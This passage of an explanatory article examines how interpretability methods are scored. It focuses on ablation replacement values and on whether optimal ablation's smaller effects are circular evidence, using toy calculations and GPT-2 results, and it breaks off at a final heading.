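# Evaluation scores that reward interpretability methods for hiding effects

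## How interpretability methods are validated, and what makes a score circular

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain why a neural network produces the outputs it does. Its methods yield claims such as "this part of the network matters for this task" or "these words in the input decided the answer". Researchers can seldom check such a claim against a known answer, so they support it with a numerical score that should be good when the explanation is right. But a method can also score well because someone tuned it on that score, or because the score favours methods that show small effects.

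### Components, activations and interventions

A network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own list of activations. Each layer updates that list by using attention heads to bring in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward block to process the result. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on: a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer, a direction in the space of activations, or the connection between two parts.

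Researchers intervene on a component by overwriting its value while the network runs and letting everything downstream recompute. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure with two prompts. The researcher runs the model on "The capital city of France is", gets "Paris", and stores all the activations. The same prompt with Italy gives "Rome". The researcher then runs the France prompt again, but with one component set to the value it had in the Italy run. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carried something on which the answer depends. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that this comparison can't detect the effect of anything the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city, because it stays the same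 throughout.

Ablation is the kind of intervention that shows what the model does without a component. Something has to go where the old value was. Zero ablation puts in a zero, mean ablation the component's average value, and resample ablation its value on another randomly drawn input. Counterfactual ablation uses the value from a matched input that lacks only the information relevant to the task. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the cost of the removal as

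Δ = P(model with the component ablated) − P(intact model)

where P is the average loss, measured against the intact model's own outputs. (The correct answers do not enter into it, so the model's mistakes count as behaviour to preserve.) This Δ is the ablation loss gap, and a large one marks an important component.

### The missing answer key

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people design the procedure that trains a network but do not specify what the network learns. An explanation of the network therefore cannot be checked against a specification. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, compare this with grading a classifier, where the evaluator has the correct labels, which are withheld from the classifier. They call this privileged information. Someone evaluating an explanation usually has only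 the model, which was also available to the explanation method.

More data of the same kind may not show which interpretation of a neuron is correct. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model with training text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One of the model's neurons fires on sentences about these doctors and makes the translation masculine. The neuron could be detecting doctors, in which case the model may be choosing grammatical gender by profession, which would be a bias. It could also be detecting men, in which case the model is doing nothing wrong. Both interpretations fit every sentence in the training text, so only a different kind of sentence can distinguish them.

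In some cases the correct explanation is known, usually because researchers built the model or the data to have one. The Tracr compiler turns a short written program into a working transformer, so researchers know what each part does. The InterpBench benchmark consists of such models, retrained so that their weights look more like those of ordinary networks while the known computation stays the same. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 transformers of this kind, with 163 annotated components, as its test set. Zhou and Shah instead planted an answer in the data. They gave film reviews random labels and inserted a word such as "excellent" or "terrible" to match, so that a model trained on the reviews could succeed only by using the inserted word. These tests cover only mechanisms that someone knows how to plant. InterpBench's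 training also penalises any contribution from outside the intended computation, which ordinary training does not, so a method that does well there may still struggle on a model trained in the ordinary way.

### Three families of method

Some methods measure the importance of a model's components or of parts of its input. For components, researchers use ablation or approximations that take less compute, and they often assemble the high scorers into a circuit, a subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out a behaviour. A much-studied circuit in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For inputs, the methods produce an attribution, which explains a single output by giving each part of the input an importance value. Two common scores for attributions are comprehensiveness, which is how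 much removing the top-ranked words changes the prediction, and sufficiency, which is how much keeping only those words changes it. A good attribution should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. Both scores are meant to capture faithfulness, or how far an explanation reflects what the model actually computes, but they can disagree. In a review that calls a film great, superb and beautiful, any one of the adjectives may be enough for a positive prediction, but deleting it changes almost nothing. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to the ambiguity of a list of important words, which could mean either that the prediction depends on those words or that those words would be enough on their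 own.

A second family of methods uses probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from a model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, since activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To test whether the model uses the property, researchers try to remove it from the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The removal has to be both complete and selective. Completeness is how thoroughly it removes the property, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties.

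Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different problem. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units of explanation. One hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space and using only a few at a time. An SAE is a small network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. To check that the reconstruction preserves what matters, researchers substitute it for the original activation and run the rest of the model. Ablating the activation increases the model's loss, and loss recovered is the fraction of that increase that the substitution avoids.

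### What general frameworks ask for

These families grew up with separate scores. Barez and colleagues note that researchers judge SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity and circuits by the behaviour they recover, although both can serve to steer a model's output. Their survey of the field proposes five dimensions on which every method should report:

- whether its importance scores match the measured effects of interventions
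- how much of the behaviour the identified components account for
- whether the findings survive a change of random seed, settings or wording
- whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
- whether people can understand the explanation and use it

Other proposals set standards for the claims a method may make. Lee and colleagues want these claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adopts a definition that requires a valid mechanistic explanation to be about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain step by step, and be falsifiable.

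A method could do well on all five of the survey's dimensions partly because of how the scores work. The survey guards against some of this by criticizing the failure to compare many methods with an obvious baseline, such as random activations, and by recommending that circuits be compared with random sets of components of the same size. But none of the five dimensions covers whether someone tuned the method on the score.

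### Four ways a score can fail to be independent evidence

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, defines a circular analysis as one that gives a model a test it will almost always pass, and then accepts the model because it passed. Rubinov estimates that this affected more than three thousand studies in network neuroscience alone over about a decade. A familiar form is "double dipping", which means using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who record neurons before and after a manipulation and find no overall change. They then sort the neurons by their initial activity, and the quiet ones seem to have become more active. Noise alone would produce this result, because a higher reading tends to follow an unusually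 low one.

For interpretability, the definition can be a little narrower. A score is circular when a good value follows from how someone built or chose the method, so it gives no independent evidence that the method is right.

The simplest way to make a score circular is to optimise the method on the quantity it reports. The method can then score well whether or not its explanations are accurate. Zhou and Shah showed how vulnerable two common attribution scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, are to this by searching directly for the word ranking that does best on them. Testing on fresh inputs rules out a method that has merely memorised its examples, but the score is still the quantity the method was optimised for.

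A good score can also be guaranteed before anyone runs an experiment. Optimal ablation replaces a component's value with the constant that makes Δ as small as possible, so its Δ is provably no larger than that of zero, mean or resample ablation. An experiment can still show how large the advantage is, which the proof does not establish.

Some scores are best when the method does nothing. Selectivity is one example. An edit that leaves every activation unchanged disturbs nothing, so it gets a perfect selectivity score even though it hasn't removed the concept. Selectivity therefore means little unless it is reported with completeness.

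Last, meaningless output may score as well as meaningful output. In the best-known case, from 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis identified regions of its brain as responding to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with entirely random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, a probe could tell positive from negative better than chance, although the network had learned nothing. The same concern applies to SAEs, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs whose random feature directions were barely adjusted reconstruct activations about as well as fully trained ones.

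A score is circular if someone tuned the method on it or if the method's construction guarantees a good score. A score that favours doing nothing becomes circular once someone chooses a method because its effects are small. A score that random output can match is weak evidence, even if the method was developed honestly.

### Noise, and scores that measure the wrong thing

Circularity is easy to confuse with noise, partly because double dipping involves both. The salmon result was noise. A brain scan consists of many small volumes, and if one tests each of them separately, some will pass by luck. A standard correction for the number of tests makes the finding disappear. The kind of circularity that matters most here guarantees an advantage, which remains after such a correction and even with ten times the data. Rubinov similarly distinguishes analyses that mistake noise for discovery, whose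 results fail to replicate, from analyses that present existing knowledge as new, whose results can replicate. The harder cases in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise involve effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a randomised network.

A score can also be precise and independent of the method and still measure the wrong thing, as probe accuracy does when researchers cite it as evidence that a model uses a property. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, studied this problem in circuits. They took circuits from earlier studies and made variants of the same size by randomly swapping some components for others, and they kept every variant. They scored each variant for faithfulness by replacing the signals outside the circuit with values from other prompts and comparing the resulting output probabilities with the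 intact model's. On four language-model tasks, in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs, the score favoured the variant that agreed less often with the intact model's answers on new prompts. When the signals were replaced with zeros, the rate on one task reached 53.4%. Circularity cannot explain this conflict, because the experiment used no search algorithm and optimised nothing. However, the standard for the better circuit is itself a score that depends on replacing signals outside the circuit. The experiment therefore shows that two reasonable measures of the same thing can conflict, but not whether either has found the true mechanism.

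### When optimising a score is the right thing to do

Whether optimising a score is a problem depends on what the score is then used to show. If the score defines the aim, optimising it is the right way to pursue that aim. An engineer who wants a small network to imitate a large one should train it to do so, and can report how closely it matches as the result. Using the same score as evidence that the small network works the same way inside needs separate justification.

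Lenders in the United States must by law give the principal reasons when they turn down an applicant. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to pick them: compare the applicant with an approved reference profile, switch the factors from the reference's values to the applicant's in every possible order, average each factor's effect on the credit model's score, and name the factors with the largest averages. Shanklin and colleagues derived a faithfulness score that this procedure implicitly maximises. The sets of reasons that do best on it are exactly those the procedure selects, so a regulator could conclude from a perfect score only that the bank had followed the procedure.

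Whether a notice gives the principal reasons depends on whether that score suits the purpose. This has to be justified by something outside the score, namely the rules on what a notice must disclose and the legal purpose of notices. The choice of reference profile, among others, needs the same justification, because a different reference can put different reasons at the top of the notice. The official interpretation of the rule gives two examples of a reference, the average of all applicants and the average of those at or just above the passing mark.

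## Replacing a component with the value that does least damage

An ablation result depends on what replaces the component, just as a lender's reasons for refusing credit depend on the reference profile. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) explains that this is because a transformer has no null value, meaning a setting of a component that counts as "switched off". Any replacement is therefore a choice, and different choices can make the same component seem much more or less important.

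### From an intervention to a number

To compute the ablation loss gap, a researcher first chooses a task, in the form of a collection of inputs such as the sentences about Mary and John. On each input x the intact model gives an output M(x), which for a language model is a probability for every possible next token. With the component set to a replacement value a, the output is M(x, a). A loss function L measures how far apart the two outputs are, and the average over inputs is the gap:

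Δ = average over x of L(M(x, a), M(x))

The earlier formula subtracted the intact model's loss, which is zero here because the intact model matches its own outputs exactly. The usual loss is the KL divergence, the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible answers, where p is the intact model's probability for an answer and q is the ablated model's. It is measured in nats and grows without limit as q approaches zero for an answer the intact model favours. Repeating this for every component gives a ranking of the components.

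With this loss, Δ cannot be negative. If the researcher measured loss against the correct answers instead, removing a component could improve the score, for instance when the component helps with other kinds of text but hurts performance on this task. Li and Janson want an explanation to include such components because they are part of what the model does.

### Choosing the replacement

Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is an arbitrary value to the model, with no reason to be neutral. Training that switches off random layers can make zero neutral, because later layers adapt to it. Without such training, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes, a zero is typically unlike anything those layers received during training.

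*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) writes an attention head's output as a fixed average plus a part that varies with the input. Mean ablation is milder than zero ablation because it removes only the varying part instead of both. A head that added the same vector on every input would therefore have a gap of zero under mean ablation, but could have a large one under zero ablation if later layers relied on that vector. *Thinking Sparks!* still uses zero ablation, as a deliberately harsh test, and treats a large gap only as evidence that the model needs the head in some way.

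Resample ablation averages the loss over many randomly drawn replacement values, while mean ablation inserts the average value. Suppose a neuron is always either 0 or 10, equally often. Resampling inserts only 0s and 10s, but mean ablation inserts a 5, which never occurs in normal use, so later layers could respond to it in any way.

These two methods delete information that varies across the inputs supplying the replacement and keep whatever is constant across them, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. For example, every prompt in the Mary and John task, which researchers call indirect object identification, contains one name twice, and the model should answer with the other name. An average over such prompts still carries the fact that some name occurs twice, which is part of what the model must work out. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which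 described the GPT-2 circuit for this task, found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead, averaging over prompts with the same sentence structure but no repeated name.

Counterfactual ablation replaces a component's value with the value it takes on a partner prompt, chosen separately for each original prompt. For "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the partner could be "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave the apple to". Only the names differ, so a value from one prompt should fit reasonably well into the other. The choice of partner determines which components the experiment can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several options for this task. Changing only the second "Mary" to "John" reverses the right answer, which picks out components that track the answer. Changing all the names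 detects the widest range of components. Each new task needs its own pairs, and some tasks may have no good ones.

How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on the model and on how much of it is ablated. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the units most involved in various grammatical phenomena, once with zeros and once with means, and compared the losses in accuracy. In five of the seven models, the two sets of results correlated at 0.988 or higher because average activations in those models are close to zero. In GPT-2, where average activations are often not close to zero, the correlation was 0.541. In *Through the Looking Glass*, zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven points when used to remove the parts that a prediction needed. Replacing everything except those parts preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with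 zeros and 3% with resampled values.

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean and resample ablation are all total. Counterfactual ablation is partial, because the replacement comes from a prompt that shares most of its words with the original. The common method of adding random noise to the component's own value is also partial.

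### Deletion and spoofing

Replacing a component's value can do damage in two ways, which Li and Janson call "deletion" and "spoofing". Deletion is the loss of what the original value conveyed about the input, and spoofing is the harm from whatever the new value conveys instead. The new value may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may contradict the information in other components, so that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training. Li and Janson want a component's importance to reflect only deletion.

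A model with two possible inputs illustrates the difference between removing a component's information and spoofing it. The model answers "yes" to one input and "no" to the other with certainty, and it relies on one component to tell them apart. If that component's information disappeared, a sensible model would give each answer 50% probability, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the researcher instead copies in the component's value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite. The copied value is normal for that component, so restricting replacements to realistic values does not prevent spoofing.

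*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places replacement values on a scale defined by pairs of prompts with opposite answers. The component's value on the original prompt is +1, its value on the partner prompt is −1, and 0 is halfway between. A replacement value of zero or a mean can fall anywhere on this scale, and its position differs from prompt to prompt, so an experimenter who uses either one doesn't control how far the component moves towards the opposite answer.

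One can also test for disturbance directly, with a control. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, did this for image classifiers. Mean ablation shifts each channel of a block's output by some amount. For the control they left the output in place and added the same shifts to it in shuffled order, which gives a disturbance of equal size at the same point in the network but unrelated to what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model the control did practically as much damage as the ablation. The difference, averaged over blocks, was between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points of accuracy (a 90% interval), while the average ablation cost 0.34 points. In DeiT-Small, a model that uses only attention, some real ablations were worse than their controls by as much as 4.2 points. An ablation gap can thus be mostly lost content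 in one network and mostly disturbance in another, and the gap by itself doesn't reveal which. (The control is not a pure measure of spoofing, since a shuffled shift need not resemble any other input.)

### The optimal constant

Every total ablation removes all of the component's information about the input. If one total ablation does more damage than another, Li and Janson argue, the extra cannot come from deletion, so it must be spoofing. They therefore look for the replacement with the smallest gap. Write g(a) for the average loss when the component has the same value a on every input:

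g(a) = average over x of L(M(x, a), M(x))

a* = the value of a that makes g(a) smallest

Optimal ablation sets the component to a* on every input, and its gap is g(a*). Some spoofing can remain, because every value the component could take may convey something false. A component that normally carries exact information about the input may have no value that suits a wide range of inputs.

The proof that no total ablation has a smaller gap is short. Let R be the replacement in any total ablation: a constant for zero and mean ablation, a random value for resampling. Look only at the runs in which R happens to equal some value a. Since R is independent of the input, these runs contain the usual mix of inputs, and their average loss is g(a). The gap over all runs is therefore an average of values of g, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest value that g can take:

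Δ(any total ablation) = average of g(R) ≥ g(a*) = Δ(optimal)

The proof requires the replacement value to be independent of the input. Without that requirement, a component could be replaced with its own value on the same input, which does no damage and so beats any constant, but removes nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, whose replacement values also depend on the input.

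The mean is the best constant in one special case, when the loss is squared distance and the model's output is linear in the component's value. Real networks are far from linear, and no formula gives a* for them. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, so they report the gap for the best constant they found.

### A component that decides every answer

A small example shows how far apart the methods can be. A component has the value 1 on 90% of inputs and 0 on the other 10%. When it is 1 the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99, and when it is 0 a probability of 0.01. Nothing else affects the answer. In between, the log-odds of "yes", meaning ln(p/(1 − p)), change linearly with the component's value a. Since ln(0.99/0.01) is 4.595, this gives

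log-odds of "yes" = 4.595 × (2a − 1)

Zero ablation leaves the answer unchanged on 10% of inputs and reverses it on the other 90%. Each reversal produces a KL divergence of 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.99), or 4.50 nats, so the average over all inputs is 4.05 nats.

We can find the optimal constant by working backward from the output. Fixing the component makes the model give "yes" the same probability on every input. Under KL divergence, the best such probability is the average of the intact model's probabilities, 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892. Its log-odds are 2.11, which corresponds to a component value of about 0.73. The losses, in nats, are as follows.

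| Ablation | Value inserted | Probability of "yes" | Loss when the value was 1 | Loss when the value was 0 | Gap Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.01 | 4.50 | 0 | 4.05 |
| Resample | 1 (90%) or 0 (10%) | 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.45 | 4.05 | 0.81 |
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.006 | 3.61 | 0.37 |
| Optimal | 0.73 | 0.892 | 0.08 | 2.15 | 0.29 |

For a component that decides every answer, the largest gap is fourteen times the smallest. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, zero ablation moves the component to −1 on the "yes" inputs and leaves it at +1 on the "no" inputs. Zero is the most damaging constant in the component's range. The optimal constant is at about +0.46 on the "yes" inputs and −0.46 on the "no" inputs.

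The optimal gap is small because "yes" is nearly always the right guess. If the component were 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the other half, the optimal gap would be 0.64 with the same model. The mean would be 0.5, which is also the best constant, so mean ablation would give 0.64 as well, and zero ablation would give 2.25. No mix of inputs can raise the optimal gap above 0.64, because setting the component to 0.5 gives a gap of 0.64 for every mix.

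### The 156 components of GPT-2-small

Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2-small, ablating each of its 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks separately. For mean ablation, they averaged over 20,000 prompts, with a separate average for each position in the sentence. They pooled the late positions because prompts differ in length, and the average at the final position of the longest prompt would have been that prompt's own value, so the replacement would have contained information about the prompt. Optimal ablation also used a separate constant for each position, with the late ones pooled. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names with distinct random names.

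| Ablation | Average Δ | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the optimal gap is about a ninth of the zero gap and a third of the mean gap. The theorem guaranteed only that it would be no larger than either. If spoofing includes any damage that a better constant would have avoided, as Li and Janson define it, then it makes up at least 89% of the zero gap and 67% of the mean gap at the median.

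The counterfactual and optimal gaps are close for the median component, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap. This difference must come mainly from components with large counterfactual gaps, which a search for important components would pick first. Li and Janson point out that counterfactual ablation does more damage than optimal ablation even though it removes less information, since its replacement can still carry facts about the prompt. They take this as evidence that most of the measured loss is spoofing.

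The last column compares how the methods order the components, which the theorem does not cover. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods give the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the standard because its replacements fit the rest of the sentence and so should rarely contradict it. Optimal ablation comes closest to that standard, at 0.907, although it uses no hand-made pairs. However, neither method provides a known correct answer, so their agreement does not show whether the smaller gap is more accurate.

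Zero ablation's 0.590 shows that the choice of replacement value can change which components appear important, as well as how important they appear. This result may be partly specific to GPT-2. In models whose average activations are near zero, zero ablation and mean ablation insert almost the same value, so zero ablation should do about as well as mean ablation.

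## Whether the smaller measured effect is the truer one

Li and Janson regard the optimal gap as both the smallest and the most accurate measure of a component's importance. They start by asking how well the model could have performed the task, at best, without that component.

1. A component's importance is the difference between the intact model's performance and the best performance possible without the component, with the rest of the model unchanged.
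2. "Without the component" means that the replacement value carries no information about the input. All total ablations meet this condition, so they all delete the same information.
3. If one total ablation does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing, the false information that a replacement conveys.
4. The smallest gap contains the least spoofing, so it is the best measure of importance.

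The argument depends mostly on step 1, because the definition of importance already contains the word "best". Someone who defines importance differently can accept that total ablations delete the same information and still reject the conclusion. Li and Janson concede that they have no fully precise definition of importance and that there may be no rigorous way to show that any one measure is correct.

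### Why a smaller gap is not evidence of accuracy

The theorem about optimal ablation holds for every component of every network, including networks with random weights, so a smaller gap isn't evidence that the method is accurate. Li and Janson also take the size of the reductions in GPT-2-small to mean that spoofing dominated the older measurements. But that conclusion relies on step 3 of the argument, which attributes everything above the optimal gap to spoofing, so it isn't separate evidence for the argument.

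A smaller gap is not always a truer measure of a component's effect, or there would be no reason to stop at constants. Retraining the rest of the network to cope without the component would usually reduce the gap further and, like a constant, would restore no information about the input. Li and Janson rule this out because they want to interpret the model as it is, and retraining produces a different model. That limit is sensible, but it comes from a view about what to hold fixed, not from the search for the smallest gap.

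They also do not fully minimize the gap in their own experiments. A component sends its output to many later components, and the researchers could fit a separate constant for each connection they ablate. None of these constants would carry information about the input, and the smallest achievable gap could only fall or stay the same. They use one constant per component instead, partly because separate constants might increase the model's computational capacity. In giving this reason, they concede that a replacement can carry no information about the input and still contribute something that a missing component would not.

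### The best achievable without it, and what it does as the model runs

In the toy example, one component decides every answer, yet its optimal gap is only 0.29 nats. The gap here is the mutual information between the component and the answer, which is how much knowing the component's value reduces uncertainty about the answer. That uncertainty is 0.342 nats without knowing the value and 0.056 nats with it, a reduction of 0.286.

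The component has a much larger effect in the running model, where switching it from 1 to 0 moves the probability of "yes" from 0.99 to 0.01, whatever the input. A researcher who wants to know what controls the answer would want to see that effect. In Li and Janson's terms it is spoofing, but it is also how the component normally affects the answer, since later layers act on whatever value it passes on.

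The two quantities can differ greatly. If only one input in a thousand led to "no", the optimal gap would fall to about 0.0045 nats, although the component would still determine every answer. Mean ablation would give almost the same figure, so the problem in this case is averaging over the task, not the fitting. A component that made a chatbot refuse one request in a thousand could look negligible for the same reason.

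If the optimal gap is large, no constant can replace the component. This is good evidence that the model needs what the component conveys, though some spoofing may remain. If the gap is near zero, some constant does almost as well as the component on average. Li and Janson treat this as confirming that the component gives the model no relevant information for the task, but that conclusion is too strong if the information matters only on rare inputs.

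*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which describes a method for splitting a network's weights into simpler parts, uses a stricter standard. It counts a part as unimportant on a given input only if ablating it by any amount, alone or in any combination with other unimportant parts, leaves the output unchanged. A part with one harmless replacement value and many harmful ones could therefore count as unimportant under Li and Janson's test but not under this one.

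Zero does mean "missing" in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random parts during training. Li and Janson accept that zero ablation measures deletion accurately in such a model. They advise against retraining a model just to get this property, because retraining changes the model and encourages several components to share the same work. Networks that already have the property would still make a useful test, which Li and Janson do not report. The optimal gap should be close to the zero gap in these networks, and any shortfall would indicate how much the fitted constant was contributing.

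### What a fitted constant can smuggle in

A constant can give the model a good deal of information about the task, though none about a particular input. In the toy example, the fitted value makes the model answer "yes" with its average probability, 0.892, which the intact model never gives on any single input. The fitting procedure found the task's most common answer and supplied it through the component.

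Something similar could happen in the Greater-Than task, which Li and Janson also use. The prompts resemble "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", and the model should continue with a two-digit number higher than 12. A constant that pushed the model towards high numbers would make it right for most starting years without using the year in the prompt. Mean ablation also keeps whatever the prompts have in common, but fitting goes further because it searches for the constant that most reduces the loss.

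Ablating more components gives more freedom in fitting the constants that replace them. In GPT-2-small, fitting one constant vector for every attention head and feed-forward block means choosing about 18,000 numbers. Li and Janson acknowledge that, with enough freedom, fitting the constants could amount to fine-tuning the model to do the task. But they argue that replacing components with constants only removes computation, because constants add no new way of transforming the model's internal values.

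They also acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model was not previously using, but they consider this unlikely for a complex task, because a model that kept many dormant mechanisms would be wasting capacity. Self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one, weakens that argument. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backup components, including in GPT-2-small on the Mary and John task.

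### The evidence from circuits

To test a circuit, Li and Janson keep its connections and ablate all the others. In this test, a small gap means that the circuit is a good explanation. Minimising the gap therefore lowers the estimated importance of a single component, but makes a circuit look like a better explanation.

GPT-2-small has 32,491 connections in their scheme. For each type of ablation, they searched for the circuits with the lowest loss at various sizes, using an algorithm that learns a probability of keeping each connection. They then refitted the constants for each circuit they evaluated, over 10,000 batches of prompts. With 1,000 connections kept on the Mary and John task, circuits under optimal ablation had 62% lower loss than circuits under mean ablation, and 88% lower loss than circuits under resample ablation.

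Optimal ablation has most of this advantage by construction. For any given circuit, the best constants cannot do worse than the means or resampled values, so the best circuit under optimal ablation cannot do worse either. This guarantee does not strictly cover the experiment, because the means varied across positions in the sentence while each fitted constant was the same at every position. Achieving a lower loss despite that restriction makes the fitting a little more impressive, but it doesn't make the loss a better measure of what the circuit contributes.

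The loss was also 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, a comparison for which the theorem offers no guarantee. Li and Janson again attribute the difference to spoofing. The comparison is still uneven, because they trained the constants to reduce this loss and counterfactual ablation has nothing to train. They mention no separate test prompts for the circuits. Memorising individual prompts is probably a minor problem, since the prompts come from templates. But test prompts from the same templates could not show whether the constants had encoded the common features of the task.

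Li and Janson ran a control with random circuits of similar size to test whether fitted constants could make any set of connections perform the task. They trained the constants for only 200 batches to save computing time. The losses, in nats, were as follows.

| Task and circuits | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, random | 4.529 | 6.527 | 4.264 | 2.723 |
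| Mary and John, found by search | 0.264 | 1.779 | 0.191 | 0.176 |
| Greater-Than, random | 1.010 | 2.109 | 1.785 | 0.900 |
| Greater-Than, found by search | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.029 |

Random circuits remain far worse than the ones found by search, which rules out the simplest version of the fine-tuning worry, that the constants can do the task by themselves. A check on a smaller sample suggested that longer training would not help the random circuits much. The constants might still make up for what is missing from a circuit that contains most of the right mechanism.

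The table also shows a lower loss for counterfactual ablation on Greater-Than, at 0.021 against 0.029. With the full 10,000 batches, optimal ablation had the lowest loss on that task too. Its lead there seems to depend on long fitting, as one would expect if part of the lead came from the fitting itself.

### Agreement with circuits that people found

Li and Janson compared the best circuits from their search with the ones researchers had already worked out by hand for both tasks. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% lower loss than the human-found one on the Mary and John task, and 42% lower on Greater-Than. Under the other methods, the search found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% lower loss on the first task and 70% to 84% lower on the second. The human-found circuits look close to the best possible only under optimal ablation.

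Li and Janson count this in the method's favour because those circuits came from careful study and so arguably contain the important components. The researchers who found the circuits used mean and counterfactual ablation, so nobody selected the circuits to do well under optimal ablation, which gives the result some independence. But the inference only works if the circuits are almost complete. If they leave out something important, a high score for them is too lenient.

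Refitting the constants for each circuit could produce that leniency by making up for missing parts. On the Mary and John task, circuits found by search have about 94% lower loss than random ones under both mean and optimal ablation, which gives some reason to doubt that fitting evens out all differences. Fitting might still make up for what is missing from a nearly complete circuit but not from a random one. A researcher could settle the matter using models with a planted mechanism, by removing a known part of the circuit, refitting the constants and checking whether the omission still raised the loss.

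### Locating facts in GPT-2-XL

Optimal ablation does not make every effect smaller. Li and Janson also applied it to causal tracing, a technique for finding where a model retrieves a fact. It involves three runs of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The model first runs normally and predicts "Paris". The researcher then corrupts the words "Eiffel Tower" and runs it again, which makes "Paris" less likely. In the third run the words are still corrupt, but the researcher restores one component, or a group of neighbouring layers, to its value from the normal run. The score is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

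share recovered = 1 − (average shortfall after restoring) / (average shortfall before restoring)

The shortfall is how far the probability of the correct answer falls below its level in the normal run. Researchers usually corrupt the subject by adding random noise, but Li and Janson replaced the subject with a fitted constant. They fitted the constant on 60% of the prompts and evaluated it on the other 40%.

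Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while the highest share for any group of five attention layers with noise was 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The training minimised the shortfall after restoring, which pushed the recovered share upwards and partly explains the higher peak with the constant. The lower average with the constant is better evidence than the peak because it occurred despite this upward push.

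However, this is not evidence that the gentlest replacement is the most accurate. The constant disrupted the model more than noise did. The correct answer had an average probability of 30.6% in the normal run, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. Noise leaves some information about the subject in place, so the experiment compares partial removal with total removal. Comparing the constant with the average subject, or with a randomly drawn one, would have isolated the benefit of fitting, but Li and Janson compared it only with noise.

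The choice also affected the evidence for earlier research, which had suggested that the last word of the subject was a special site for retrieving facts in the middle feed-forward layers. With noise, restoring five feed-forward layers at that word alone recovered 19.3%, more than half of the 33.8% recovered by restoring them at all the subject's words. With the constant, the figures were 11.1% and 35.2%, which suggests that the earlier words matter more than researchers had thought. There is no known correct answer to check either set of figures against, and Li and Janson leave open whether better localisation helps with practical tasks such as editing a fact.

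### A test on quantities the constants were not fitted to

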